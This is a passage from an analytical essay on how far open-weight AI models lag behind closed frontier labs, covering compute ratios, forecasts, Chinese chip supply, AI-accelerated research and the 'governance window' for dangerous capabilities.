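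Scores without a ceiling usually don't converge. Fogelson and colleagues found that well-behaved scores converge if and only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm rises by a fixed amount each time the number of zeros in the FLOP count doubles, so going from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² FLOP raises it only as much as going from 10¹³ to 10²⁶.

The ECI rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, while task length grows far faster. If the labs' effective compute kept growing 14-fold a year and a rival's 3.9-fold, the ECI gap would widen by the same amount every year. If both grew at the same rate, the ECI gap would stay constant, but the difference in task length would still increase.

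The proof applies only to the very long run, and the labs may pull further ahead before the gap narrows, even on a test with a ceiling. It also assumes that the rival keeps benefiting from better chips and methods. If the labs keep more of their methods secret, the rival improves more slowly and convergence takes longer. But the labs can keep outspending everyone only if their revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

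Open developers such as Moonshot don't fit the meek model well, because they have raised billions and are increasing their training compute. The argument applies better to universities and small companies. They can expect cheap models to become good enough for more and more fixed tasks, but never to match the labs' models on the longest tasks.

### What forecasters expect

In April, Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls and weak domestic chip production would limit Chinese developers. He was less certain about later years. He quoted Tang Jie, then chief executive of Zhipu, who had said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Ho's forecast is mainly about R, since he doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold compute gap.

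Nathan Lambert's forecasts for open models became more pessimistic during 2026. In February, he thought that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to stay six to nine months behind. In March, he argued in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the gap was more likely to grow than shrink. He expected closed labs to move into long, specialised tasks in fields such as law and healthcare, where the training data isn't on the public web. These labs can also hide the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning more easily than they can hide a model's answers.

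By mid-2026, Lambert expected American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) gives another reason, that the labs can learn from the many people who use their agents at work. Lambert also predicted that Chinese open developers could run short of money before the end of 2026, and that the effect would show in their models three to nine months later.

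Most of Lambert's reasons imply a lower e. But he had already expected the labs' larger budgets to produce a growing lead, and was surprised that they hadn't. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, which so far doesn't fit his prediction about funding. By Raschka's count, its models were also closer to the frontier at release in November than in July. These facts don't refute a forecast about 2027, and Lambert thinks benchmarks miss much of what makes closed models better.

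Cloutier and colleagues report the trend most favourable to open developers. If the time needed to catch up kept halving with each era, it would be about 2.4 months in the next one. If G stayed the same, halving the lag would require R ÷ e to fall to its square root, so a 2.5-fold disadvantage would have to shrink to about 1.6-fold. That is possible, but the trend rests on only three eras. They also argue that the trend is less bad for the leading labs than it looks.

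Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, expect developers who can't get much more of it to fall behind. They also doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate. If it can't, progress at the frontier could slow considerably. If everyone slows down, the lag gets longer in months, as in the table of scenarios. But if only the labs slow down, so that their training compute doubles each year while open developers' grows fivefold, R falls from 10 to 4 within a year. With e at 4, open developers would then have caught up.

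These forecasts disagree less than they seem to. Ho and Mertens and colleagues assume that the labs will keep a large compute lead, and Lambert adds that open developers will find it harder to copy and borrow. Cloutier and colleagues extend a trend without modelling its causes. The causal arguments imply that the gap will stay the same or widen, but it has not widened steadily so far, which is a good reason not to be too confident in that prediction.

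### Data centres and Chinese chips

The labs' data-centre plans will probably raise R. Ho expects single sites that cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. To keep R at 10, open developers must also increase their training compute about fivefold a year. DeepSeek has a little more than doubled its training compute each year. At that rate, R would more than double every year, and the lag would grow by about three and a half months a year. Moonshot has scaled up faster, tripling its training compute in the six months after Kimi K2.5 if the rough estimate for Kimi K3 is right.

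Chinese developers' access to chips is less certain. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's best chip for the year is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei therefore produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

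Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner can't fit as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips, wiring thousands of them together and stacking circuits. But its stacked AI chips won't arrive until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans its own for 2028.

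A four-year lag in chips wouldn't put Chinese models four years behind. If R rose to 25 and nothing else changed, the lag would be

ln(25 ÷ 4) ÷ ln 15 ≈ 8 months

Developers can also make up for slow chips by using more of them to train a model. If all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 were its best type, they would equal about 750,000 H100s. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, they could do the arithmetic to train a model like Kimi K3 in little more than a day. But many companies share those chips and need them for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. The year's output is also less than half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

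A domestic shortage therefore raises R only if Chinese developers also lose access to foreign chips. The US rule of November 2026 makes that more likely, while smuggling and loopholes in rental rules make it less likely. Ho expects China's chances of catching up in chip production to improve in the longer run.

### Leading labs using AI for research

The labs also use their own models to develop better ones, which raises G and could lower e. The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose conclusions Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

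Twice the speed corresponds to G = 225. What that does to the lag depends on whether open developers speed up too.

| | Everyone speeds up | Only the labs speed up |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 months | 4 months |
| One year later | 2 months | 8 months |
| Two years later | 2 months | 14 months |

The right-hand column is an extreme case because it assumes that the labs keep the entire acceleration to themselves for two years. In practice, researchers change jobs, and open developers have capable research agents of their own. But Anthropic evidently believes it has something worth hiding, since it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

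Better models can also widen a lead by making research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional ECI point has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points would then make a lab's research about

1.09⁸ ≈ 2

times as productive as an open developer's. The difference is smaller if the open developer can use the labs' public models for its research, and larger if the labs use models they haven't released.

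Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. The 9% figure is well below that, but they think it has been rising. At 15% per point, an 8-point lead would make research three times as productive. But the labs would still need compute to test the additional ideas, so progress might not be three times as fast.

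### Which companies publish their weights

R compares the labs with the best-equipped companies that still publish their weights, so it can change suddenly when a company starts or stops publishing, even if no one buys more chips. Ho describes how often companies change their minds about this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024. By April 2026, Meta reportedly meant to keep its next model closed, though it also planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1.

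If Meta released its best models, the gap could shrink a great deal. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab used computing capacity equal to about 1.0 million H100s, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. With R at 1.7 and no efficiency advantage, the lag would be about two and a half months. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights instead, the lag would grow, but on Raschka's measure it could have been at most 177 days on 3 December, because Amazon's Ergo was that far behind.

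Lambert argues that few companies have a financial reason to give away models that cost billions to develop. Nvidia is the clearest exception, because people who build on open models buy its chips. Developers can also earn money by selling cheap access to their open models, as Moonshot and Zhipu do with subscriptions for programmers. If that income doesn't cover the cost of training, fewer companies will compete at the open frontier and R will rise.

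### How long a dangerous capability stays in few hands

The lag is also roughly how long a few companies control a new dangerous capability. Developers of closed models can monitor customers and block misuse, but once an open-weight model has the capability, anyone can download it and the release can't be undone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for hacking at six to seven months. Software companies with access to the best closed models have about that long to find and fix the flaws that such models can exploit.

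They have less than a year in every scenario in the first table. The labs could extend the period by hiding their methods, or by giving a model to defenders before its general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Faster progress that everyone shares would shorten it.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only a few organisations have the strongest models a "governance window". During this period, governments can regulate those organisations directly, and the organisations can learn to handle the models safely, though they may also use the time to gain power. Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute become less effective as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

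Some dangers depend only on whether a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheaply trained models to cross such thresholds eventually. Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly. Against these, defenders with better models may keep an advantage even after older capabilities have spread.

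The period could last much longer if nobody published the weights of a dangerous model. Others would then have to train their own. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls about 3.9-fold a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3.9 ≈ 3.4 years

If methods improve tenfold a year, catching up would take only about 1.7 years. Withholding weights could therefore limit a capability to a few developers for years instead of months, but only if every developer able to train such a model withheld its weights.
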